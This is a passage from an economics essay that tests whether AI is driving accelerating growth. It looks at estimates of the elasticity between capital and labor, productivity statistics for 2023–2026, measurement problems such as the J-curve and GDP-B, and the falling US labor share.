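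Other patterns in the Korean data fit that result. In about 42,000 yearly observations of firms, firms with more software relative to their output later had faster sales growth and a falling labor share. Firms with more equipment showed no significant change in labor share. In Aum and Shin's fitted model, cheaper software explained about half of the decline in Korea's labor share between 1976 and 2019. About 31 percent of this effect came from the growth of software-intensive firms, which already paid a smaller share of their income to labor, and the rest came from changes within firms.

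In a later version, Aum and Shin revised the elasticities only slightly, to 0.6 for equipment and 1.6 for software, but changed their explanation more. They now attributed two-thirds of the fall in Korea's labor share between 1990 and 2018 to software, with half of that effect coming from higher markups, the margins that firms charge over cost. A falling labor share in a software-intensive firm can thus reflect pricing power as well as the replacement of workers.

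Even so, this is the best evidence that part of information capital meets Nordhaus's condition. With the growth rates used earlier, information capital's share of income would take about 81 years to rise from 5 to 80 percent if σ is 1.7, and 167 years if σ is 1.25. Neither figure describes all information capital, because Aum and Shin count computers as equipment, and their estimate for equipment is well below one.

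### Early estimates for AI

Software written before 2020 could follow rules but not draft a contract, so its σ may be a poor guide to that of current AI. Direct estimates for AI are scarce. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models developing economies, uses the elasticity between AI capital and formal labor as its key parameter and notes that the available estimates are for traditional capital.

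Markets for AI models show how buyers respond to price. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy the same model from several providers. From daily changes in price between providers, they estimated a price elasticity just above one, which means that a 10 percent price cut raises usage by slightly more than 10 percent and spending hardly changes.

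This is an elasticity of demand rather than σ, but for an input that makes up a small part of a firm's costs, the price elasticity of total demand is close to the elasticity of substitution between that input and all others. The OpenRouter figure covers one model from one provider, so it includes customers who switched to a cheaper seller. Total demand probably responds less, which would put short-run σ at about one or lower. Firms that have months to redesign their work can respond more. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that Demirer and colleagues cite, estimated that companies' spending on direct access to models grew from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. Better models and new uses contributed to that growth, so it cannot be used on its own to calculate an elasticity.

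AI laboratories also provide evidence, because they combine researchers with computing power, or compute, and the relative price of the two has changed enormously. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the first equation of this section by regressing research compute per employee on the ratio of wages to compute prices. The slope was 2.58, so compute and researchers appeared to be close substitutes.

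Whitfill and Wu then measured the input in near-frontier experiments instead of computations. Testing an idea for a leading AI model may require an experiment at nearly the scale of that model, and such experiments have become more expensive as models have grown, even though each computation has become cheaper. With this change, their estimate of σ was −0.10. The economic model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for inputs that firms can use only in fixed proportions.

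The difference matters for the research feedback that could drive an explosion. If AI systems could do all the work of researchers and σ were near zero, a fixed stock of research compute would limit progress no matter how many AI researchers the laboratory ran. If σ were 2.58, better reasoning could substitute for experiments. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed a σ of one for compute and scientists, which lies between these results.

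Neither estimate is secure. A different way of calculating compute prices lowers the first from 2.58 to below one, at 0.89. For the second, Whitfill and Wu took a ratio of research to training compute of one to three from a press report about one company in one year, and applied it to every company and year. This assumption holds the number of possible frontier experiments constant, so the estimate depends entirely on changes in headcount.

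Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They propose that laboratories give randomly chosen teams more staff or more compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling researchers alone would add almost nothing but doubling both would add a great deal, the inputs are complements.

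The data also predate a large change in how the laboratories work. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI did no research before 2025. Cunningham and colleagues quote a statement from OpenAI that, by July 2026, the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

Cunningham and colleagues also tried a shortcut that does not require σ. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. They calculated that AI progress would accelerate without added inputs if a one-point gain raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents arrived is 9 percent, and that figure has been rising. The elasticity between compute and researchers still matters, because it determines how fast the 9 percent would shrink if compute became the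 bottleneck.

### When machines take over more tasks

All these estimates come from periods in which machines could do only some kinds of work. A researcher could correctly report different values of σ for the same firm, depending on the length of time studied. Suppose a firm's product requires 100 tasks in fixed proportions, with machines doing 60 and people 40. If machines become 10 percent cheaper, the firm cannot use more of them this year, because extra machine work is useless without more human work, so σ is zero. Over several years, the lower price makes it worthwhile to automate four more tasks. Machines then do 64 and people 36, which raises the ratio of machine work to human work by about 19 percent, so σ over the longer period is about 1.6.

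Ongoing automation can also bias the regressions on income shares. In the task model of the previous section, automation and capital accumulation can cancel out, so that capital's share of income stays the same while capital per worker grows. A regression without a trend would then have a slope of zero, implying a σ of exactly one. A researcher might therefore estimate a σ near one in an economy where capital and labor are strong complements and automation is advancing steadily.

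The potential output of such an economy depends less on σ than on how many tasks are left for people. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) uses a production function with separate terms for the two, in which no amount of capital can raise output beyond a limit when σ is below one. If σ is 0.5, that limit is the output of people working without machines, divided by the square of the fraction of tasks they still do. Unlimited capital could therefore raise output fourfold with half the tasks automated, 100-fold with 90 percent automated, and 10,000-fold with 99 percent automated. In all three cases, a researcher who held the set of automated tasks fixed would measure a σ of 0.5.

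*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) explains why the set of automated tasks might keep growing. In its model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task, so firms use whichever is cheaper, but the tasks can be strong complements to one another. Doing a task generates data that make machines better at that task and sometimes at related ones. Law firms' case files, for example, can train a system to do legal work. The data workers generate can therefore make machines cheaper than people at a task, and firms then automate it.

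With a fixed stock of capital, this process is powerful but slow. The fraction of tasks left to people eventually declines as a power of time. If it fell in proportion to one divided by time, reaching 1 percent would take ten times as long as reaching 10 percent. A core of sectors that share useful data may also automate early while people still do most of the work elsewhere, so an average σ for the whole economy would be a poor measure of σ in the core.

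Once firms can also accumulate capital, growth becomes explosive in finite time. This holds even if tasks are strong complements, additional data bring steeply diminishing returns, and capital wears out quickly. Data improve the machines already in use and also open new tasks to machines, and the stock of data never wears out. Farboodi and colleagues point out that, unlike in Nordhaus's result, capital and labor need not be gross substitutes at any moment before the explosion. A test for σ above one could therefore be negative throughout that period.

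This result comes from a model whose assumptions favor automation. The list of tasks is fixed, so people never move into new kinds of work. The model also assumes that data stay useful forever, although a record of how insurers handled claims in 2010 may be of little use after the rules change. Finally, it assumes that machines can learn every task from enough data. If they can't learn some tasks, the limit that Wossnig describes still applies.

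### Tasks that stay scarce

An elasticity can change over time, whether it starts above or below one. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* makes this point against a growth forecast that assumes a constant σ between remote work, which AI could do, and all other work. Production has many stages, each with its own elasticity. Suppose that a house needs design, where remote work easily replaces work on site, and construction, where it does not. As remote work becomes cheap, construction becomes nearly all of the cost, and σ for the whole house falls toward the low value for construction.

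The same can happen inside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model that needs two algorithms, which initially use equal amounts of compute. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, total compute falls by 45 percent. Improving that algorithm alone can never bring the saving above 50 percent. They expect growth to come in spurts, with progress accelerating until the neglected part dominates.

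Nordhaus's simulation is open to this objection because it covers such a large increase in capital. With σ at 1.25, capital's share can rise from 30 to 80 percent only if effective capital per worker grows about 70,000-fold. No data set used to estimate σ spans a change of that size, and stages of production that matter little today would determine the outcome long before capital had grown that much. The data-driven model gives the opposite reason for distrusting a constant σ, since firms also have the most to gain from automating scarce tasks. Which force is stronger depends on how quickly machines learn the tasks that become expensive, and σ does not measure that.

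## Testing whether productivity growth is rising

Rising productivity growth is the only sign that all three mechanisms in the growth models eventually produce. But Nordhaus warned that productivity growth can also rise for reasons unrelated to a singularity. An economist who finds a rise therefore has to check whether it exceeds the usual fluctuations, and then whether better machines caused it.

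### Choosing a measure

Nordhaus ran this test on total factor productivity (TFP). This is an odd choice because, in his own model, TFP would not grow even during a takeoff if statisticians measured capital perfectly. Labor productivity is the better measure of acceleration, and TFP helps explain what causes it.

Both measures also rise when firms use their existing workers and equipment more intensively. Suppose orders at a bakery rise by 5 percent, and the bakers meet them by working faster and keeping the ovens full. Recorded hours and equipment stay the same, so productivity rises by 5 percent, but it falls back as soon as orders do. The economist John Fernald's quarterly TFP series, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, includes a version that removes such changes. Effort isn't recorded directly, so Fernald infers it from hours per worker, since busy firms tend to increase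 hours and effort together.

The length of the period matters too. Annual TFP growth in private nonfarm business was 3.9 percent in 2021 and −1.1 percent in 2022, according to *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database. The pandemic and the recovery from it explain much of that swing. Quarterly figures fluctuate even more and depend on which firms they cover. In the fourth quarter of 2025, labor productivity grew at an annualized rate of 1.8 percent in nonfarm business but 5.4 percent in nonfinancial corporations, according to The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026*.

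### Nordhaus's long series

Nordhaus compiled TFP growth by decade from 1890 to 2014, using Robert Gordon's estimates and a series of his own. Growth rose from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and slowed sharply after 1970. From 2000 to 2014 it averaged 1.0 percent a year. In the simulation described earlier, output growth rises from the start, by an average of about 0.14 percentage points a year over the first three decades. A peak half a century ago is hard to reconcile with that, so Nordhaus called the result "decidedly negative".

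Labor productivity would have led to the same conclusion. The table shows average annual percentage growth in the private nonfarm business sector, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

| Period | Labor productivity | TFP | Capital per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
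| 2024 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 2025 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

Nordhaus's mechanism should appear in the last column, because in his model growth accelerates when each hour of labor has more and more effective capital to work with. Capital per hour has grown faster since 2019 than in the 2010s, but more slowly than in the 1990s or the early 2000s. Nothing in the table looks like the start of an unprecedented trend.

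A negative result can rule out a gradual acceleration that has already begun, but not a singularity that begins suddenly later. If firms automate tasks one after another, productivity growth can stay normal until machines can do nearly all of them.

### Growth from 2023 to late 2026

Productivity growth since 2023 has been faster than Nordhaus found. Labor productivity in nonfarm business rose by 2.0 percent in 2023 and 3.0 percent in 2024, according to CME Group's *US*, a summary of the official release. The BLS initially estimated growth of 2.2 percent for 2025, and FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026) reports the revised figure of 2.1 percent.

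Productivity grew at an annualized 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, after three weaker quarters of 1.8, 0.3 and 2.1 percent. The average of all four is just under 2 percent, close to the official figure of 2.1 percent over the year. Growth over the year had been 2.2 percent one quarter earlier, so the annual pace did not rise. In manufacturing, Newsroom America reported annualized growth of only 0.3 percent for the third quarter.

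The 3.6 percent is also a first estimate, and recent first estimates have moved a good deal:

| Quarter | First estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |

The first-quarter figures for 2026 come from Quartz (2026). For the second quarter, the first estimate comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the later one from 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). A typical error would leave third-quarter growth between about 3 and 4.5 percent and change the growth over the year by about 0.2 points at most.

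Averages over several years are steadier. Business-sector output per hour grew by 2.5 percent a year between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2026, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026). That compares with 1.5 percent from 2005 to 2022 and 3.3 percent from 1996 to 2004. Starting in 2023 raises the recent average a little because it leaves out the fall in 2022. The average since 2019, which includes both the pandemic boom and the slump after it, is 2.2 to 2.3 percent. Both recent averages are above the growth rate of the 2010s but below that of the internet boom.

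The latest quarterly TFP figures are weaker. TFP grew by 1.1 percent over the four quarters to the second quarter of 2026, but Fernald's version, which adjusts for how intensively firms use their capacity, fell by 0.4 percent (San Francisco Fed, *Total Factor Productivity*, 2026). Fernald estimates that more intensive use of capacity added about 1.5 points to TFP growth. Labor productivity grew by about 2 percent over the same four quarters. More capital per worker and a more skilled workforce contributed about 0.9 points of that, which more than offset the fall in adjusted TFP.

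The adjusted growth rate fell from 2.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to −2.2 percent three quarters later. Technology does not deteriorate that quickly, so it would be a mistake to take the decline literally. But the adjusted series still provides no evidence that new technology is already raising growth across the economy.

### Has AI caused the pickup?

In February 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, wrote in the *Financial Times* that the AI productivity take-off was finally visible. He estimated that productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the previous decade's average of 1.4 percent (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The BLS had just cut its estimate of 2025 job gains from 584,000 to 181,000, while output was still growing at a healthy pace, which implies higher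 productivity. Brynjolfsson argued that firms were moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase", but cautioned that only several more periods of sustained growth could confirm a trend.

Later data supported the direction of this argument. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 through the third quarter of 2025 and left its output estimates unchanged. The revisions, together with growth in the fourth quarter, raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year.

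Official productivity growth for 2025 was 2.1 percent, below Brynjolfsson's estimate of 2.7 percent, although growth from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025 was 2.5 percent. When he wrote, forecasters put annualized GDP growth in the fourth quarter at 3.7 percent, but the first official figure was 1.4 percent. If he relied on that forecast, the shortfall would lower average growth for the year by about 0.14 points, which explains only a quarter of the gap. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* was closer, with an estimate of 1.9 percent.

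Productivity grew at an ordinary rate of 2.1 percent in 2025, between the averages since 1987 (2.0 percent) and since 2019 (2.2 percent). If a harvest had begun in 2025, growth should have been faster than in 2024, but it was slower.

The timing of AI adoption is another reason to doubt that AI explains the recent productivity growth. According to survey data cited by The Economist, workers used generative AI in only 4.1 percent of working hours in late 2024, at the end of the best recent year for productivity. By mid-2025 the share had risen to 5.7 percent. Studies of AI in real workplaces find average productivity gains of 15 to 30 percent. Gains of that size in the additional 1.6 percent of hours would raise overall productivity by about 0.25 to 0.5 percent, which is The Economist's estimate of the boost over a year. The magazine considers this estimate too generous, because workers may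 not use all the time they save productively and because somebody has to check and correct the AI's output.

This arithmetic could miss the most important users. Brynjolfsson has found a small group of firms that use AI agents to automate whole streams of work, finishing in hours what used to take weeks. Suppose agents took over tasks that once filled 1 percent of all working hours and cut the time people spend on them by nine-tenths. That would free 0.9 percent of hours, more than the upper end of The Economist's range, with much less use of AI. The survey data end in mid-2025, so they can't show how common such automation has become since.

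Other explanations do not involve AI. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, argued in a September 2026 interview that the gains largely predate AI. He credited a decade of ordinary automation, slower hiring after firms had overstaffed during the pandemic, and capital spending (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). The overstaffing explanation fits the timing well, but a decade of automation fits it badly because productivity grew by only 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019.

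The Economist adds that tighter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is low. If 1 percent of the workforce leaves and those workers produced half as much as the average, productivity rises by 0.5 percent although nobody has become more productive. The BLS adjusts for changes in the age, education and sex of the workforce, and the contribution of those changes to productivity growth rose only from 0.3 percentage points in 2024 to 0.4 in 2025. This small increase weakens the explanation but does not refute it, because the adjustment does not include immigration status or industry.

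There is, however, some direct evidence that AI is raising productivity growth. Stephen Brown of the consulting firm Capital Economics found that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell. He concluded that AI's contribution was large. AI may well have helped, since programmers adopted it early, but an industry that sells AI equipment during an investment boom could show the same pattern without using any AI.

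### A comparison with the 1990s

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), by Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster, uses a statistical model in which the economy switches between long periods, or regimes, of high and low productivity growth. The model estimates the probability of each regime from how closely the data match it, taking into account that regimes rarely change. With data through the end of 2025, the probability of a high-growth regime was 57 percent based on labor productivity and 21 percent based on TFP adjusted for utilization.

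Abdelrahman and Foerster regard the gap between these figures as a reason for cautious optimism, because a similar gap preceded the boom of the late 1990s. In 1996 labor productivity began to outpace TFP, as firms bought computers before they had learned to make full use of them. With data only through 1997, the same model gives rising but uncertain probabilities, and the one based on labor productivity is again higher.

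One precedent is limited evidence, and these estimates don't include the weak TFP data for the first half of 2026. More important for the singularity, a high-growth regime in this model is a repeat of the 1990s, in which growth moves to a higher level and stays there until the regime ends. Even a 100 percent probability of being in that regime would therefore not be evidence that growth will keep rising. After the last such regime, growth fell by half.

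### Unmeasured progress in business technology

Productivity growth may be accelerating without showing up in the statistics. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued in 2015 that Silicon Valley was producing an explosion of productivity that nobody knew how to measure. Nordhaus designed his sixth test to check whether growth is accelerating unmeasured.

The test relies on how measurement errors pass from one industry to another. Suppose that information technology makes up 10 percent of an airline's costs and that the quantity the airline uses, adjusted for quality, grows by 30 percent a year. If statisticians record growth of only 10 percent, they underestimate the growth of the airline's total inputs by 2 percentage points. The better technology still helps the airline carry more passengers, whom statisticians can count, so they overestimate the airline's TFP growth by 2 points.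 Unmeasured progress in information technology would therefore appear as rapid TFP growth among the firms that buy it.

Nordhaus looked for accelerating productivity growth in BLS data for 1987 to 2014, concentrating on industries whose output is easy to measure, and rated the test negative. Computer and electronic products stood out, with TFP growth of 8 percent a year, and a few other industries did well, but there was no general acceleration. The industries that accelerated most, which included data processing and fishing, had little in common.

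Later data for manufacturing point the same way. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) found that TFP fell in 65 of 86 detailed manufacturing industries in 2022 and in 70 in 2023. Output fell in 64 industries in 2023, so weak demand probably explains part of the decline. These data predate most business use of generative AI. However, the BLS now publishes estimates for major industries through 2025, so economists can repeat the test for the years when adoption began.

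The test works best where technology is a large share of costs. If technology makes up only 2 percent of an industry's costs, understating its growth by 10 percentage points adds 0.2 points to the industry's measured TFP growth, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. The absence of a broad acceleration in TFP therefore rules out enormous hidden progress in the technology that firms buy, but not moderate progress.

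Nordhaus also went too far in concluding that errors in measuring business technology don't affect total productivity growth. For services that firms use up in production, such as internet access, the error lowers both the seller's measured output and the buyer's measured inputs, and the two effects cancel. But when a firm buys a server as an investment, GDP includes the server as a final product. If statisticians underestimate how much servers have improved, they also underestimate GDP growth, unless the servers are imported, in which case the errors in investment and imports cancel.

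### Errors in consumer prices

When consumers buy technology, no later user's TFP can reveal the measurement error, so Nordhaus estimated an upper limit for the error. In 2002 Americans bought $1,217 billion of information technology goods and services, about 11 percent of GDP. Consumers made 23 percent of these purchases, or about 2.5 percent of GDP. Nordhaus assumed that the statistics underestimate productivity growth in the products consumers bought by 10 percentage points a year, which he considered larger than the true error could be.

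The 2017 revision puts the effect on total growth at 0.025 percent a year and says that this barely changes the productivity slowdown. But 10 percent of 2.5 percent is 0.25 percent, ten times as much. Nordhaus does the same kind of calculation correctly earlier in the same appendix. He takes the economist Jerry Hausman's estimate that official prices overstated telecommunications inflation by 2 points a year, applies it to 2.3 percent of consumer spending, and gets 0.05 percent.

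The correct figure weakens the remark about the slowdown, because a quarter of a point is about a fifth of the drop in labor productivity growth between 2000–2007 and 2007–2019. The conclusion about the singularity still holds by a wide margin. The products in question make up 2.5 percent of GDP, so statisticians would have to underestimate their growth by 120 points every year to miss 3 points of overall annual growth.

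Measurement error can hide an acceleration only if the error grows. If official growth is always a quarter of a point too low, true growth is higher in every period but rises no faster than official growth. The error could grow if consumers spent a larger share of their money on badly measured products, or if the statistics fell further behind product improvements each year.

### The productivity J-curve

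A new technology can also make productivity look worse before it looks better. When electric motors replaced steam engines, factories at first became only slightly more efficient. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned the factory floor. Redesigning work, cleaning up data and training staff are investments, but accountants and statisticians mostly treat them as current costs. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve because measured productivity dips and then climbs.

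A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. For two years it assigns ten of them to reorganize the business around AI. In the third year they return to their normal jobs, and the new methods make everyone 15 percent more productive.

| Year | Measured output | Measured growth | Output including reorganization | True growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.0 million | | $10.0 million | |
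| 1 | $9.0 million | −10% | $10.0 million | 0% |
| 2 | $9.0 million | 0% | $10.0 million | 0% |
| 3 | $11.5 million | +28% | $11.5 million | +15% |

The official figures first show a fall in productivity that did not happen, then a gain nearly twice the true one. The curve is smoother for the whole economy because firms reorganize at different times, but the error can still accumulate. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used stock market values to estimate how much unrecorded investment accompanied computers and software. They found that counting it would have put US TFP about 16 percent above the official level by the end of 2017.

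The J-curve complicates the sixth test. Reorganization artificially lowers an industry's measured TFP growth, while unmeasured improvement in the technology the industry buys artificially raises it. If both happen at once, measured TFP growth can look normal.

The possibility of a J-curve also makes the current data difficult to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported that executives perceive larger gains from AI than researchers can find in measures such as revenue, and that the Fed attributed the gap to "delayed output realizations". One would expect such a gap early in a J-curve, but also if executives were too optimistic. In another survey, cited by The Economist, nine in ten senior managers saw no measurable effect on labor productivity. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, said in February 2026 that AI was everywhere except in the macroeconomic data, and that a J-curve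 might or might not explain this.

The idea is testable because measured growth is too low only while unrecorded investment is rising as a share of output. If that share goes from 2 to 3 percent in one year, measured growth is about 1 point too low that year. If the share then stays at 3 percent, the error disappears. For measured growth to stay 1 point too low for ten years, firms would have to raise the share by about 10 percentage points.

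Unrecorded investment could not hide explosive growth for long. Suppose the economy grew by 20 percent a year while the statistics showed 2 percent. Unrecorded investment would have to reach 15 percent of output in the first year, 28 percent in the second and 56 percent in the fifth. By then more than half of the economy would be devoted to reorganization, which labor surveys would surely reveal. The J-curve could still hide the first years of a modest acceleration, and its upward part could make a one-time gain look like the start of a takeoff.

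### Free goods and GDP-B

Many digital services are free, so they have no weight in Nordhaus's calculation however much they improve. GDP includes some of their value through advertising, but the advertising revenue from a service may have little to do with what the service is worth to its users.

GDP-B (the B stands for benefits), a measure proposed by Brynjolfsson and other economists, adds this missing value. Researchers ask people how much money they would accept to give up a service for a month, and hold some of them to their answers so that participants have a reason to be honest. Suppose 200 million Americans use a free translation app and would need an average of $10 a month to give it up. The app is then worth $24 billion a year to them, or about 0.08 percent of a GDP of roughly $31 trillion. If it became popular within a year, it would raise that year's growth in GDP-B by about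 0.08 percentage points. When researchers applied the method to Facebook, they found that its benefits added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to GDP-B growth.

AI models with a free version could be worth more than that, since people use them for advice, tutoring and many other things they once paid for or did without. Adding 1 percentage point to growth every year would still require the value of free services to rise by about $310 billion annually, or about $900 per American, on top of previous increases.

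GDP-B also differs from the output in Nordhaus's model because it adds up what services are worth to their users, while the model concerns how much the economy can produce. In the model, growth accelerates because people save part of a growing output and turn it into more machines. People can't save the enjoyment they get from a free app or use it to build a data center, however large it is. If free services had produced a huge, unmeasured rise in well-being, economists would have good reason to revise their view of living standards, but this would not be evidence of the feedback that leads to a singularity.

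## Testing whether capital takes a growing share of income

When machines take over people's work, some of the income from that work should shift from employees to the owners of the machines. Nordhaus's third test is whether this shift is happening. It is one of only two tests with a positive result in the 2017 revision, and the trend has continued since. In the second quarter of 2026, labor's share of output in US nonfarm business was 52.8 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. However, the other 47.2 percent includes much more than income from machines.

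### Why an income share stands in for an elasticity

The capital share in the growth model is α, which is how much output responds to extra effective capital. Measuring α directly would require adding machines to an economy while holding everything else constant.

When firms compete, capital's share of income can be used in place of α. Suppose a region's firms rent 1,000 identical machines, produce $10 million of output a year and have an α of 0.3. Adding 1 percent more machines, or ten, would raise annual output by 0.3 percent, or $30,000, so each added machine contributes $3,000. Competing firms bid the annual rent per machine up to that amount. The 1,000 machines then earn $3 million a year, which is 30 percent of output and matches α.

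Firms with market power break this link, because they charge more than it costs to produce one more unit. If μ is the ratio of price to that cost, then in the simplest case

labor's share = (1 − α)/μ

With α at 0.3 and no markup, labor gets 70 percent of income. If firms raise their prices to 10 percent above cost, labor's share falls to 63.6 percent. An economist who estimated α as the remaining 36.4 percent would conclude that capital had become more important in production, although the technology had not changed.

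Nordhaus counts all income other than labor compensation as capital's share. This includes these extra profits, depreciation, mineral royalties and some income that is really pay for work. He therefore considers the measured increase an upper limit.

### How measurement choices change the trend

Nordhaus ran the test on the whole economy and on nonfarm business, which produces about three quarters of GDP. An important difference is that only the whole-economy data include the rent that statisticians treat homeowners as paying themselves. Most of this rent counts as capital income, so rising rents increase capital's share of the whole economy even if machines have not replaced any workers.

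In *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, Matthew Rognlie (2015) found that housing accounted for the entire increase since 1948 in capital's share of income, net of depreciation, in large developed economies. Outside housing, the share fell until the 1970s and then recovered. The nonfarm business figures leave out owner-occupied housing, so the rent homeowners are assumed to pay themselves cannot explain the record low of 2026.

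Subtracting depreciation can also change the trend. Suppose output is $100, of which $60 goes to labor and $12 pays for replacing worn-out equipment. Capital's gross share is 40 percent, and its net share is 28/88, or about 32 percent. If firms switch to computers and software, which need replacing sooner, depreciation might rise to $17 while labor income falls to $56. The gross share then rises by 4 percentage points, but the net share rises by less than one. Nordhaus's test requires the gross share because α describes gross output. The net share better reflects what owners of capital gain.

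Self-employment income poses a different problem because it combines pay with a return on capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees in their sector. If a dentist who owns a practice works 2,000 hours a year and makes $300,000, while employees earn $50 an hour, only $100,000 counts as labor income and the other $200,000 goes to capital. Growth in the income of such practices would raise capital's measured share. *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, by Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin (2013), attributes about a third of the decline in the official labor share to this procedure.

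### Software, research and market power

BEA began to count software as investment in 1999 and research and development in 2013. It had previously treated both as running costs. If a firm has $100 of value added under the old rules and pays $65 to its employees, including $2 to programmers who write software for its own use, labor's share is 65 percent. Under the new rules, the software counts as $2 of additional output, so value added is $102 and labor's share is 63.7 percent. If the firm later moves staff into programming and pays programmers $5 out of the same $65, labor's share falls to 61.9 percent under the new rules but stays at 65 percent under the old ones.

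Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng (2020) found in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* that this effect explains the entire long-run decline in the US labor share. The share has no downward trend under the old rules.

This finding weakens Nordhaus's test less than the housing finding does, because software is information capital and an economy approaching a singularity should devote more of its output to producing it. But BEA generally values a firm's own software at what it cost to write, so capital's recorded income rises as soon as the firm pays its programmers, whether or not the software ever replaces a worker. The finding also means that the capital-share test partly repeats the test for a rising share of information capital, so the two positive results are not independent.

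Market power is the other leading explanation. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger, 2020) estimates that the average US markup rose from 21 percent above cost in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. By the formula above, this rise alone would lower labor's share by a quarter of its 1980 level. The actual fall was smaller, so either the estimate is too high or α declined at the same time.

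Simcha Barkai (2020) reached the second conclusion in *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*. He calculated what capital costs firms by multiplying the value of their assets by the return that investors require. For US nonfinancial corporations, both this cost and labor's pay fell as shares of output over about 30 years, while the share going to pure profit rose. If he is right, α fell even though the measured capital share rose.

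In *Accounting for Factorless Income* (2019), Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman doubt this method because it implies even higher profits in the 1960s and 1970s than in recent years, and because estimated profits rise almost automatically when interest rates fall. Some of the unexplained income may instead be a return on capital that statisticians don't record.

### The projection to 80 percent

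Nordhaus found that capital's share rose by about 0.2 percentage points a year after 1990 and by 0.47 points a year after 2000. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share reaches 80 percent. He projected that if the post-2000 trend continued, the share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years depending on the sample period. His summary table lists 100 years, which is somewhat longer than the projection implies. The 20-year margin does not account for the possibility that something other than machines caused the trend.

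Since then labor's share has fallen further, though not steadily. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes indexes of labor cost per unit of output and of output prices, and their ratio shows how labor's share of business output has changed since 2017. The ratio fell 3.5 percent between 2017 and 2025, and another 3 percent by the second quarter of 2026. If the share in nonfarm business moved the same way, it fell from 56.4 percent to 54.5 percent and then to 52.8 percent, with almost half of the decline in the second, much shorter period.

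The latest figures can still change. Hiring Lab reported an initial estimate of 54.1 percent for the first quarter of 2026, but *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives a later figure of 53.7 percent. That 0.4-point revision is nearly as large as a year's change at Nordhaus's pace.

A second measure, from the national accounts, is employee compensation as a share of gross domestic income (GDI), all the income earned in producing GDP. It fell from 53.0 percent in 2021 to 50.9 percent in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA)'s *Shares of gross domestic income*. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports the latest figure and attributes it to the Commerce Department, BEA's parent.

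Profit data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis are consistent with that drop of 1.3 percentage points, from 50.9 to 49.6 percent. Corporate profits rose by $590 billion, at an annual rate, over the second and third quarters of 2026, according to the bureau's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). If profits had grown only as fast as GDP in current dollars, they would have risen by about $150 billion. The difference of about $440 billion is about 1.3 percent of GDI.

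Main Street Independent adds that 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which employees receive less than half of the nation's income. The comparison with 1929, when the Bureau of Economic Analysis put the share at 49.5 percent, is misleading because far more Americans then worked for themselves as farmers and shopkeepers, and this measure does not count their income as compensation. The other 50.4 percent in 2026 also includes self-employment income and sales taxes, so it is not capital's share.

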